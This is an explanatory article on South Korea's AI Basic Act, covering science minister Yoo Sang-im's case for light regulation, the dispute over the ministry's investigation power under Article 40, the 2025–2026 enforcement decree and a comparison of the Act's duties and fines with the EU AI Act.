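# Yoo Sang-im on promoting AI and limiting its regulation in South Korea

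## Yoo Sang-im, the AI Basic Act and the position he took

Yoo Sang-im is a South Korean materials scientist who served as the country's Minister of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) from 16 August 2024 to 16 July 2025. He came to the post from Seoul National University, where he worked on superconductors and magnetic materials, and he belonged to no political party. While he was in office, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence, also translated as the AI Framework Act. Yoo argued that the law should help the AI industry grow and restrict companies as little as possible.

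Yoo's opinion of the AI Basic Act still mattered after parliament passed it because the Ministry of Science and ICT, which he led, both promotes the AI industry and enforces the Act against companies in it. Lawmakers had also left the government to decide many of the Act's practical details before it took effect on 22 January 2026.

### A law he inherited

Yoo did not write the Act. Sangchul Park's 2026 law-review article *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* traces it to a national AI strategy of December 2019, which named "allow first, regulate later" as the direction for AI rules. The ministry then gave the drafting to one of its agencies and convened four successive expert task forces between 2020 and 2023. Eleven bills followed, and a parliamentary subcommittee merged them in February 2023. The merged bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024. Much of the resistance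 concerned a clause that would have written the allow-first principle into law. Civil-society groups campaigned against the clause, and the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it.

The next Assembly started again with nineteen bills. Five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides jointly, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's client note *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). Lawmakers dropped the allow-first clause and replaced the term "high-risk AI" with "high-impact AI". The Assembly's science committee approved the combined text on 26 November 2024 in a unanimous vote, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved the text on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December.

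Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG's AI research institute, also wanted a light law. At a committee hearing in September 2024, he suggested that lawmakers set a minimal set of standards and refine it as public discussion continued (The Korea Times, 2024). Ten months after the hearing, he succeeded Yoo as minister.

According to Park, the ministry mainly wanted a legal basis for its support programmes. Its officials have implied informally that they had to include regulatory articles to win the support of progressive lawmakers and civil-society groups, without which the bill would not have passed. Park also thinks the ministry wanted a broad law so that it could claim authority over AI ahead of rival agencies. Park was involved in the debate, having advised the ministry in 2021 against the model it chose and later worked on proposals to amend the Act. Still, if Park's account of the officials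 is right, Yoo's wish for minimal restriction was close to what his ministry had wanted from the beginning.

### What the Act contains

South Korea was the first country to put national strategy, industrial promotion and regulation of AI into a single law, according to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). The strategic part requires the minister to draw up a national AI plan every three years and gives a legal basis to a presidential committee on AI and to the AI Safety Institute, a state research body. The industry chapter has fourteen articles, which cover research funding, training data, data centres, help for start-ups and small firms, skilled workers and regional clusters. The chapter on ethics and trust has ten. The first four concern ethical principles, voluntary ethics committees and government support for certification, and the other six place duties on companies.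 The current table of contents, published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), shows three articles added to the industry chapter and none added to the chapter on ethics and trust.

Counting articles is a crude measure, since one strict duty can outweigh a dozen offers of help. How much the duties matter depends first on which systems they cover. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the translation published by CSET, defines high-impact AI as a system that may significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and is used in a listed area. The list includes energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, government decisions about public services, and the assessment of school pupils. The government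 can add areas by decree. Generative AI means a system that produces text, sound, images or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of the data it received.

Drawing on Shin & Kim's summary and Park's translation, the duties and their penalties look like this:

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Providers of products using high-impact or generative AI | Tell users in advance that the product runs on AI | Yes |
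| 31(2)–(3) | Providers of generative AI and of realistic synthetic media | Label the output as made by AI | Only for defying an order |
| 32 | Providers of systems trained with very large amounts of computation | Assess and reduce risks, monitor for accidents, report to the ministry | Only for defying an order |
| 33 | All AI providers | Check whether their system counts as high-impact | None |
| 34 | Providers of high-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results where feasible, protect users, keep a human in charge, keep records | Only for defying an order |
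| 35 | Providers of products using high-impact AI | Make an effort to assess effects on basic rights | None |
| 36 | Large foreign providers | Appoint a representative in Korea | Yes |

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000. A company that sells hiring software without a plan for managing its risks breaks Article 34, but the ministry can fine it only after investigating, ordering it to stop or correct the fault, and finding that it disobeyed. Even the full fine would be a minor expense for a large firm, so the Act puts pressure on companies mainly through the ministry's orders and the time and reputation they could lose in an investigation.

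How heavy the Act is in practice also depends on the enforcement decree, the government's detailed rules under a law. Shin & Kim told clients at the end of 2024 that the decree would set the scope of high-impact AI and the specific standards and procedures for meeting the duties, with more detail to follow in ministerial notices and guidelines. Article 32, for example, applies to systems above a certain amount of training computation, but the Act gives no number. The government chose 10^26 operations, a level that Park notes no Korean model had reached. A lower figure would have burdened domestic firms. The guidelines on high-impact AI also limited the Act's burden. The ministry said in January 2026 that few uses met the definition apart from cars that can drive themselves without a human in most conditions.

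Yoo's ministry began this work in January 2025 with a task force of about 80 experts, but he left two months before the first drafts appeared in September. In November, the Ministry of Science and ICT, now under Bae, opened the draft decree to public comment and promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The final decree is dated 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a later review from the Stimson Center, judges the preparations made during 2025 insufficient.

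### From nominee to minister

Yoo Sang-im supported a soft approach to regulating AI before he became minister. On 31 July 2024, while he was awaiting his confirmation hearing, the MLex reporter Choonsik Yoo (2024) wrote in *South Korean science-minister nominee supports soft approach in AI policy* that the nominee defended the country's soft approach and backed the proposed basic law because it put innovation ahead of prescriptive rules. The nominee also defended the science ministry's lead role in AI policy. The two views are consistent, because a soft approach is easier to guarantee if the ministry responsible for the industry's growth also writes and applies the rules.

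Neither view was new. Two weeks earlier, before President Yoon Suk Yeol had announced Yoo's nomination, Second Vice Minister Kang Do-hyun gave a long interview, published as *South Korea's vice ICT minister talks AI with MLex* (Choonsik Yoo, 2024). Kang called the bill "basically a law for the promotion of innovative policies" and said that it contained a minimum of regulation. Kang was a career official who had spent most of three decades in science and technology agencies, and the second vice minister's office was in charge of the ministry's AI policy. The soft approach was therefore settled ministry policy when Yoo arrived, and it dated back to the 2019 strategy, before the government that appointed him took office. Yoo added a minister's public commitment to it as the bill became law and the drafting of the decree began.

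In the same interview, Kang described a balance between encouraging innovation and protecting users and others affected by the technology. Kang also hoped for quick passage, but the government could not secure it alone because opposition parties controlled the Assembly. Yoo faced that opposition from the start. Asia Economy's *Yoon Approves Appointment of Yoo Sang-im as Minister of Science and ICT* reported that the president had asked the Assembly for a report on Yoo's hearing by 12 August, received none, and appointed him without it.

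In his inaugural speech on 16 August, Yoo set the goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three countries in AI. Asia Economy's *What is Minister Yusang-im's Mission at the Ministry of Science and ICT?* lists his proposed means, including better infrastructure, "regulatory innovation" and the enactment of the AI Basic Act. He thus treated a law that would create new duties for companies as a way to make them more competitive. In October he said the next year or two would decide whether the country could become a leader in AI.

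### December 2024

On 3 December President Yoon declared martial law. The Assembly voted it down within hours and turned to impeachment, and the AI bill, which had been on course to pass by the end of the year, stalled. Eight days later Yoo spoke to reporters at a hotel in Seoul and asked for their support. He said that the country needed the law quickly and that little remained to be done once the judiciary committee had dealt with it (Asia Economy, *Minister of Science and Technology Yusangim*, 2024). His predecessor, Lee Jong-ho, had similarly pressed the previous Assembly in May. Park considers speed the ministry's overriding aim throughout, ahead of the completeness or coherence of the text.

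The judiciary committee's session on 17 December supports Park's claim. When a lawmaker questioned the bill's treatment of military AI, Yoo replied that a basic law should go ahead as a basic law, and that matters needing their own rules could be covered by separate legislation later. A culture ministry official then asked for a clause requiring generative AI developers to disclose lists of their training data, for the benefit of copyright holders. According to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, Yoo answered that the government had settled the matter that morning and that the official had not followed the proper hierarchy. The committee passed the bill without the clause. Its chair shared Yoo's priorities and proposed passing the law first and fixing any gaps by amendment.

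There was a sound argument for this approach. The earlier bill had failed after years of negotiation, and a second failure during a constitutional crisis might have left the country without a general AI law for a long time. But the approach also moved disputed questions from parliament, where the ministry's opponents had votes, to later bills that might never come and to a decree that the government would write.

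On 19 December, two days after the committee vote, Yoo spoke at an awards ceremony for AI companies. Asia Economy's *AAA2024 Minister Yusangim* (2024) reports him as saying that the law would balance developing the industry with building trust. He then described a mostly industrial programme, with a large expansion of national computing capacity, tax reductions, big investment funds and measures to create demand for AI across the country. At a press briefing on 23 December, he said more directly that the decree would follow the principle of minimising regulation.

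His comment on the day the Act passed had the same emphasis. In the announcement by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024), Yoo said that the law would remove uncertainty for companies and encourage large-scale public and private investment, and he called it a milestone on the way to the world's top three. He added that its enactment was "not the end but the beginning", which Asia Economy's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* also quotes. The next steps he wanted were the quick drafting of the lower-level rules, new support for industry and the construction of a national computing centre. The ministry's summary of the Act in the same announcement mentions the prevention of risks, but the remarks it quotes from Yoo do not.

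Park observes that the ministry spoke of "balancing" promotion and regulation before the Act passed and of a "pro-innovation" law afterwards. The emphasis did change, but less sharply than Park's contrast suggests. Kang had used both kinds of language in a single interview in July, and Yoo promised minimal regulation three days before the vote. Talk of balance suited a bill that still needed opposition support, and it never committed the ministry to a particular level of strictness in the decree.

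### Where safety stood

Yoo did talk about safety, mostly as a subject for research and diplomacy. The main body for this work was the AI Safety Institute, which opened in Pangyo, south of Seoul, on 27 November 2024, the day after the science committee approved the bill. Yoo had also inherited this plan from Lee Jong-ho, who announced it in May 2024, around the time of an international AI summit in Seoul. Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) records Lee's remarks; ETRI is a state electronics research institute.

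The new body studies risks such as misuse of AI and loss of human control over it. It started with a consortium of 24 companies, universities and institutes, including the internet firms Naver and Kakao. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* reports that its first director, the information-security professor Kim Myuhng-joo, said at the opening that the institute would help Korean companies reduce risks that could hold back their competitiveness, and that it would not work as a regulatory body. Kim's description is consistent with Yoo's view of the law. However, when the ministry divided up the work on the Act's guidelines in January 2025, it gave the institute the one on Article 32, the safety duty for the largest systems. The institute would therefore help define what companies with those systems had to do, although it had no power to punish them.

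Yoo's most ambitious statement on safety concerned the international network of AI safety institutes, which then had ten members. In his speech of 19 December he had promised to promote joint safety research with major countries through the Korean institute. On 4 February 2025 he said that South Korea would propose taking over the network's leadership at the coming AI summit in Paris (Choonsik Yoo, 2025, *South Korea seeks to lead global AI safety institute network, minister says*). The United States, where the second Trump administration had taken office two weeks earlier, held the chair. Leading the network would have given South Korea more influence over how governments study and test AI, without adding duties for companies at home.

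## The power to investigate companies and the promise of minimal regulation

Because the fines in the AI Basic Act are small, companies worried more about being investigated. Article 40 gives the ministry the power to investigate, and the dispute over that article was an early test of Yoo's promise of light regulation.

### How Article 40 works

The ministry may open a fact-finding investigation when it discovers or suspects a violation, or when it receives a report or complaint about one. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* lists the duties the ministry can investigate: labelling AI-generated output, managing the risks of the largest systems, and meeting the standards for high-impact AI. Officials may demand data from the company, visit its premises and examine its business records. If they confirm a violation, the ministry can order the company to stop and correct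 it. Press coverage called the provision a "toxic clause" because a complaint alone could trigger an investigation, even if it came from a competitor.

According to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*, the ministry also added the article late, on 21 November 2024, the same day that a parliamentary subcommittee approved the bill. Ministry officials told lawmakers they needed the power for cases such as deepfake crimes, in which people use AI to fake realistic images or recordings. The subcommittee accepted the addition with little discussion, in a five-hour meeting that also dealt with other contentious bills. One lawmaker's aide complained anonymously that the state could now investigate companies whenever it liked, and that this contradicted the law's purpose of promoting the industry.

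Park Jun-tae, a lawmaker from the governing People Power Party, raised the matter in the judiciary committee on 17 December. According to Asia Economy, he objected that the combined bill contained investigation provisions missing from the original text, and called this an undesirable way to legislate. The history of the clause supports his procedural complaint, but the committee still passed the bill that day with Article 40 in it.

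### Yoo's assurance

Six days later, Yoo responded to the controversy at a year-end press briefing in Sejong. According to Asia Economy's *Minister Yusangim of MSIT*, he said that well-meant reports were necessary but that many were malicious. He said the ministry would not investigate every time because doing so could seriously damage businesses.

The promise concerned a power that Yoo's own ministry had requested a month earlier, and it was narrower than it may have sounded to a worried company. Yoo said officials would not investigate every complaint, but he did not rule out opening an investigation because of a complaint, and he did not explain how officials would recognise a malicious one before looking into it.

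The promise required no change in the law, because Article 40 allows the ministry to investigate but does not require it to. Any later minister could use the same discretion to investigate more often without asking parliament, so the promise gave companies no lasting protection.

Yoo connected the assurance to his promise of a decree with minimal restrictions. Kan (2024) reports in *Science minister underscores continuous technological advancement* that Yoo made this promise, along with one of maximum growth for the sector, in response to fears that the Act would hold the industry back. Yoo also intended to coordinate with other bodies involved in AI rules, including the Fair Trade Commission and the culture ministry, and to look for solutions that would benefit the industry.

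He repeated the commitment on 7 April 2025, at his first major public event after President Yoon's removal from office. The MLex reporter Choonsik Yoo (2025), in *South Korea's AI decrees to have minimum regulations, minister reaffirms*, adds that the ministry planned to hear from stakeholders that week. The US International Trade Administration (2025) told American companies about the commitment but still warned them that the law might be a regulatory challenge. The companies had another reason for caution. Yoo could not count on being in office when the ministry finished the decree, because the president who had appointed him was gone and the country was heading for an election.

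### Why companies wanted more

The research institute of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, a trade body, published "Promotion Laws That Block Industry: The Paradox of the AI Basic Act" on 31 December 2024, within a week of the Act's passage. According to Asia Economy's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, the paper accepted the goal of promoting AI but argued that the Act would work against it. The association said companies could not tell whether a new product would count as high-impact AI, because the definition depended on a "significant" effect without setting a specific standard. It saw similar gaps in the criteria for data quality and fairness, and expected the Act's duties to raise costs and delay product launches.

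The paper compared the Act with other Korean laws and found its conditions for starting an investigation far too lenient, since a complaint alone was enough. It contrasted this broad power with what it considered weak technical and financial support for companies, and called for the Act's prompt amendment.

The paper overstated the burden on companies by counting certification and advance impact assessments among the demands on them, though the Act makes neither compulsory. Its criticism of Article 40 was stronger because it followed from the wording of the law.

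The association's chairman, Park Sung-ho, made the case to parliament at a hearing on 25 February 2025 that Yoo also attended. According to Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*, he wanted the promotional parts of the Act to go ahead at once and the regulatory parts to follow in phases, after a grace period of two to three years. He argued that South Korea would be the first country to put such a law fully into effect, and that starting with the restrictions could burden the whole industry. He also asked for wider exemptions from the labelling duty.

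Park Sung-ho then turned to investigations. Companies feared that competitors would file false reports and that officials would come to investigate as a result. He noted the ministry's statement that it would use the power only to the minimum extent, but still asked it to take care not to infringe companies' rights. His request for a grace period suggests more strongly that he found the minister's assurance insufficient, because a grace period would bind the ministry for a fixed time.

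Legal experts were also dissatisfied. On the day of the hearing, the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Society set up a 65-member committee to study amendments, including changes to the rules on investigations and sanctions. Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* quotes a senior ministry official repeating the argument made in the judiciary committee in December that the government could fill the gaps later.

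The ministry offered a partial concession in April, while Yoo was still minister, when officials told a meeting of small firms and start-ups that the decree might allow exceptions to investigations. According to Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*, one participant replied that exceptions without criteria would leave officials free to interpret them as they pleased. Another pointed out that a start-up has no legal department, so answering a single malicious complaint could take enough staff and time to destroy it. Yoo had described the same harm in December, but the start-ups wanted written rules to prevent it.

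### What the decree did

The ministry missed its target of finishing the decree by the end of June 2025, and Yoo left office without publishing a draft. His successor, Bae Kyung-hoon, was prepared to go further. While still a nominee, Bae supported revising the Act itself to suspend the provision on fines, according to MLex's *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*.

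On 8 September the ministry presented a draft based on what it called "minimum necessary regulation". Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reports that the rules would begin with a guidance period, in which officials would respond to violations with advice and corrective orders before imposing fines. The ministry had not yet decided how long this period would last.

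Nine days later the ministry set out exceptions that would let it skip an investigation if it already had sufficient evidence, or if it judged that the complainant was acting for personal gain or trying to obstruct official work. Asia Economy's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* adds that officials took the standards for these judgements from existing laws on administrative investigations and civil petitions. Yoo's distinction between honest and malicious complaints was now a draft rule. The ministry also promised at least a year without fines, but kept the power to investigate and issue orders during that time.

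These criteria were only a first step toward what the start-ups had asked for. In October the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, was still asking the government to clarify how the investigatory powers would work, as Sangchul Park notes in his law-review article.

At a parliamentary audit on 29 October, Hwang Jeong-a of the Democratic Party, which was by then in government, also pressed for a longer delay, proposing that start-ups be exempt from both investigations and fines for about three years. According to Asia Economy's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*, Bae replied that start-ups felt considerable pressure from the prospect of investigations and that the government was considering a grace period for them. He was considering a grace period of more than a year for fines.

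The formal draft of 12 November, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), places the two exceptions in Article 31 and applies the grace period only to fines. With the final decree on 21 January 2026, the ministry announced that for at least a year it would investigate only in extremely exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human-rights violations. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) describes the grace period as covering corrective orders as well.

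Companies thus received a delay for investigations as well as fines, although a shorter one than Park Sung-ho had requested. The exception for serious harm also brought the power to investigate closer to the purpose officials had described to lawmakers in November 2024, when they spoke of deepfake crimes.

The detailed rules also lightened the duties. For output that stays inside a service, such as a chatbot's replies, a notice or logo on the screen is enough. Text, images or video that people download or share need either a visible or audible mark, or a hidden machine-readable mark with a text or voice notice. Deepfakes need a clearly recognisable mark. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* also reports that a system falls outside the high-impact category if a human takes part in the final decision. This is a large exclusion,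 since software that ranks job applicants, for example, might escape the duties whenever a manager makes the final choice.

Other provisions in the November draft spared companies duplicate work. A firm offering a service would not have to repeat measures that the developer of the underlying AI had already taken, and compliance with similar duties under another law would count as compliance with the Act. A company unsure whether its product was high-impact could ask the ministry, which would have 30 days to answer and could extend the deadline once by another 30.

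One dispute from Yoo's time ended less well for start-ups. At the April meeting, a representative described a company that supplies AI video-editing software to a film producer. The company feared it would be liable if it labelled its output and the producer then removed the label. Start-ups wanted the duty to label to fall on the business closest to the audience. The final rules place it on the business that directly provides the AI product, and they exempt users. Under these rules, the film producer would probably count as a user and have no duty to tell the audience anything.

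In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the privacy lawyer Min (2025) judged from the September draft that the government had made the law's regulatory functions "largely symbolic". Min cited the delay in fines, the high threshold for the safety duties and the ministry's decision not to add areas to the high-impact list. The article called the grace period "multi-year" prematurely, since the ministry had not fixed its length and later promised only a minimum of one year. When Min wrote, the ministry still intended to investigate and issue orders during the grace period, so the judgement fits the arrangements of January 2026 better than the September draft.

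Even if punishment is unlikely, complying with a law can take companies time and money. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, cited by the Stimson Center, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. When the Act took effect, an industry official told Digital Today that there was still much confusion about who the rules applied to and when.

### A competitor's complaint

Suppose a small company sells an image generator. It tells customers in advance that the product uses generative AI, but the pictures they download carry no label. A competitor reports the company to the ministry.

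Under the Act alone, the report would be enough for officials to investigate. They could ask for the company's records and visit its office. If they confirmed that the labels were missing, the ministry would order the company to add them and could fine it only if it disobeyed. If the company had also failed to notify customers in advance, the ministry could fine it for that without first issuing an order.

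Yoo's promise makes an investigation less likely but does not rule one out. Yoo spoke of well-intentioned complaints and malicious ones. The competitor's complaint is accurate, but it might count as malicious because the competitor wants to hurt a rival.

The exception in the 2025 drafts would let the ministry decline to investigate a competitor's complaint, since a competitor usually has something to gain. That would protect the company from harassment, but it would also let a real violation continue because of who reported it. The exception for sufficient evidence would help the company less. If the ministry could tell from a downloaded picture that the label was missing, it would have grounds for an order without visiting the company. It would have to examine the file, because the rules accept hidden marks and a picture that looks unlabelled may be lawful.

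Most of these questions do not matter in 2026 because of the grace period. Unlabelled landscapes or cartoons do not cause deaths or violate human rights, so the ministry would not normally investigate, issue an order or impose a fine, though it could advise the company on how to comply. But if customers were using the service to make sexual deepfakes of real people, the ministry could treat the case as exceptional and use its full powers under Article 40.

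### Enforcement in late 2026

The ministry still has a policy of restraint, but the law still gives it the power to investigate companies. The table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) shows that Article 40 and the article on fines both survived the amendment of January 2026. Sangchul Park observes more generally that the ministry adjusted the Act through its own rules instead of asking parliament to amend it. This was quick, but a future ministry could reverse many of the changes just as quickly. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* still describes the ministry's approach as "minimum regulation" and advises American companies to check their compliance before they launch a product.

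Most companies that have contacted the ministry about the Act so far have done so for advice. Jo (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, 212 of them about the transparency duties. Eight months after the Act took effect, companies were still unsure how to label output and which systems counted as high-impact. Kim (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that on 16 November a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee also criticised the lack of clarity about who bore which duties. The lawyer saw too few procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system that acts on its own causes an accident.

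Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing and AI services, views the Korean law more favourably. In October it described the law as a reference case for regulators elsewhere. Sim (2026), *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports this with a focus on the choice of guidance over punishment in the first year, which companies subject to the rules have an obvious reason to like.

The grace period's guaranteed year ends on 22 January 2027. In July 2026 the Stimson Center said it was unclear whether the government would extend the period, and recommended a phased timetable with higher penalties instead. If the ministry lets the period lapse, a complaint will again be enough to start an investigation, and companies will depend on the decree's exceptions and on the restraint of whoever is minister.

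## His comparison of Korea with the European Union

Yoo had promised to apply the law lightly, and at the briefing of 23 December 2024 he said he wanted the Act and its detailed rules to become a global standard. According to Asia Economy, he pointed out that advanced countries such as the United States and Japan still had no AI law. He thought Korea could become the world leader in AI law if its rules were neither excessive nor insufficient.

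The European Union had adopted its AI Act earlier that year, so governments looking for a model already had one. Yoo did not mention the act in the reported remark, but his hope for a Korean standard implied that the European one could be improved. He came closest to criticising it in an interview with the broadcaster KBS on 16 March 2025, when he said that countries which had concentrated on regulating AI were now turning to active investment. He cited that February's AI summit in Paris and said that the EU had announced 300 trillion won of investment in AI and France a separate 163 trillion.

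Asia Economy's *Minister of Science and ICT* also reports that Yoo listed the AI Basic Act among his achievements as the second law of its kind in the world. In these reported remarks, he does not name a specific burden that EU law places on companies, so his criticism of the European model was mostly implied.

### The case for more spending

Yoo had already used the European investment figures to ask for money three weeks earlier, on 25 February 2025, when he reported to parliament on the state of Korean AI. At that hearing, where Park Sung-ho requested a grace period, Yoo cited the EU and French plans alongside Stargate, an American data-centre project worth about 730 trillion won, and argued that Korea needed bold support too.

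South Korea had a severe shortage of computing power, according to the ministry's figures. In 2023 the country had about 2,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that many companies used to train large AI models, while Meta and Microsoft had 150,000 each. The ministry planned to reach the equivalent of 18,000 advanced chips by the first half of 2026. If the chips were comparable, that would be about nine times the country's 2023 stock, but only about an eighth of what Meta or Microsoft had that year.

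Korea was also short of researchers, and lighter regulation alone would not fix this or its shortage of chips. Yoo said the country produced only 2% of the world's top 20% of AI researchers, and that a new PhD could earn three times as much abroad as at a Korean company. The ministry proposed larger tax credits for research and investment, and a project to build a leading Korean language model.

Asia Economy's *Yoo Sang-im "Korean AI Technology One Year Behind Europe... Radical Support Needed"* quotes the minister as saying at the hearing that Korea was 1.3 years behind the United States and one year behind Europe. The figure for Europe is misleading because the ministry's source, a March 2024 survey by a state technology-planning institute, measured every region against the United States. According to a second Asia Economy report from the hearing, China was 0.9 years behind the United States,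 Europe 1.0, Korea 1.3 and Japan 1.5. Korea therefore trailed Europe by 0.3 years, or about four months. The survey predates the EU AI Act's publication in July 2024, so it cannot show whether the Act slowed Europe down.

### What the EU kept

Yoo was right that the EU had announced a large investment plan. On 11 February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, which aimed to raise 200 billion euros, or about 300 trillion won, according to Asia Economy's *EU to Invest 300 Trillion Won in AI Development*. GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* gives $51.6 billion from the EU and $157 billion from companies, so the public share was about a quarter.

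The first bans under the EU AI Act had taken effect on 2 February, nine days before von der Leyen announced the plan, so the plan did not show that the EU was giving up regulation. Governments can invest in an industry and regulate it at the same time, as Korea was preparing to do under the AI Basic Act.

Later events supported Yoo's reading in part. In July 2026 the EU amended its law through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force six days before many duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

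| Part of the EU AI Act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| Most remaining rules | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI output by certain systems already on the market before August 2026 | In force since 2 December 2026 |
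| New ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Delayed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of them only in October 2026. This delay is therefore weaker evidence of a change of policy than repealing the duties would have been.

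The Omnibus eased some rules permanently. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and that the Commission can limit duties that duplicate those in other product laws. Companies must still help their staff understand AI, though the wording of that duty changed slightly. National authorities gained enforcement powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that in practice enforcement can start only once member states have set up those authorities.

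National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause in European regulation. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the EU overregulates AI, reaches a similar conclusion with regret. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. EU officials were still defending their approach in April 2026, when Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs, rejected the claim that European regulation stifles innovation, as Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) reports.

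Because of the delay, Korea's duties for high-impact AI, which took effect on 22 January 2026, came almost two years before the EU's duties for comparable stand-alone systems. A Financial News editorial, *World's First Implementation of AI Law* (2025), had warned in December 2025 that Korea would be the first to implement such a law while the EU moved to ease its own. The editorial was right about high-impact AI, but it overlooked the European bans and the rules for general-purpose models, which already applied. The Korean government had promised minimal regulation, yet its duties for high-impact AI took effect before Europe's, although it had suspended the fines.

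### The two laws side by side

The Korean law borrows from the European one. Andrews, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, sees the EU's influence in how the Act classifies risk and in its rules on human oversight, record-keeping and transparency. But the two laws differ widely in how far they go:

| | AI Basic Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | None | Nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools |
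| Risk classes | High-impact AI, with separate duties for generative AI and very large systems | Unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, with separate rules for general-purpose models |
| Training computation that triggers extra duties | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Maximum fine for a business | 30 million won | 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses; 15 million euros or 3% for breaches of operators' duties |

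The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) and on Min, who notes that Korea's computation threshold is ten times the European one. The current list of bans comes from the European Commission's *AI Act*.

The clearest difference is that Korea's AI Basic Act contains no bans, an omission that civil-society groups in Korea opposed. For example, EU law bans the sale in the EU of software for reading employees' emotions in the office, while the Korean act does not forbid it, although other Korean laws, such as those on personal data, might restrict it.

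The lists of sensitive uses overlap more, since both laws cover hiring, lending and health care in some form. The EU also lists border control and the administration of justice, while Korea lists drinking water and nuclear materials. For systems on its list, the EU requires good-quality data, accuracy and cybersecurity. The duties that Future of Privacy Forum lists for high-impact AI in Korea mainly cover plans, explanations, human supervision and records, and do not directly include the EU's three requirements.

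Korea's law is broader than the EU's in some respects. Future of Privacy Forum points out that it covers activity abroad that affects the Korean market, and may apply to a company that has not put an AI system on sale there. The EU gives different duties to companies that develop, import, distribute and use AI, whereas Choi observes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the Korean Act sets duties without distinguishing between these roles. The enforcement decree later softened this for companies that only build services on someone else's model.

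### Fining a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won

Suppose a company with a worldwide annual turnover of 1 trillion won sells software that screens job applicants, and has no system for managing the software's risks.

Under the Korean Act, the ministry could fine the company at most 30 million won, or 0.003% of its turnover, and only if it defied an order to correct the fault.

In the EU, failing to meet a provider's duties carries a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. At about 1,500 won to the euro, the exchange rate implied by the InvestAI figures, 15 million euros is 22.5 billion won. Three per cent of the company's turnover is 30 billion won, so the higher figure applies:

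0.03 × 1,000,000,000,000 won = 30,000,000,000 won

The European maximum is therefore 1,000 times the Korean one. This calculation excludes the EU's better-known 7% ceiling because that applies to banned practices, and applicant-screening software is not banned.

In December 2026, however, the company would normally face no fine for this under either law, because Korea has suspended its fines and the European duty does not begin until December 2027. If the Korean government ends the grace period in January 2027, the company could face the small Korean fine more than ten months before the large European one. A Korean company that also sells the software in Europe will eventually have to meet the European requirements, no matter how lightly Korea regulates.

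### Too heavy or too light

Yoo hoped the Act would avoid excessive regulation, but ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, thinks it does not. ITIF approves of the national strategy and most of the industrial support, though it objects to giving small firms priority. It considers the duties on companies blunt and burdensome, and thinks they undermine the rest of the law.

One of ITIF's complaints is about the definition of an AI system as software that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions with some autonomy. ITIF fears that this could include a statistical model in a spreadsheet. The risk is limited, because most of the duties depend on what a system is used for or whether it generates content. A shop that forecasts its sales in a spreadsheet would have little to worry about, but a bank that uses a similar model to decide on loans might be affected.

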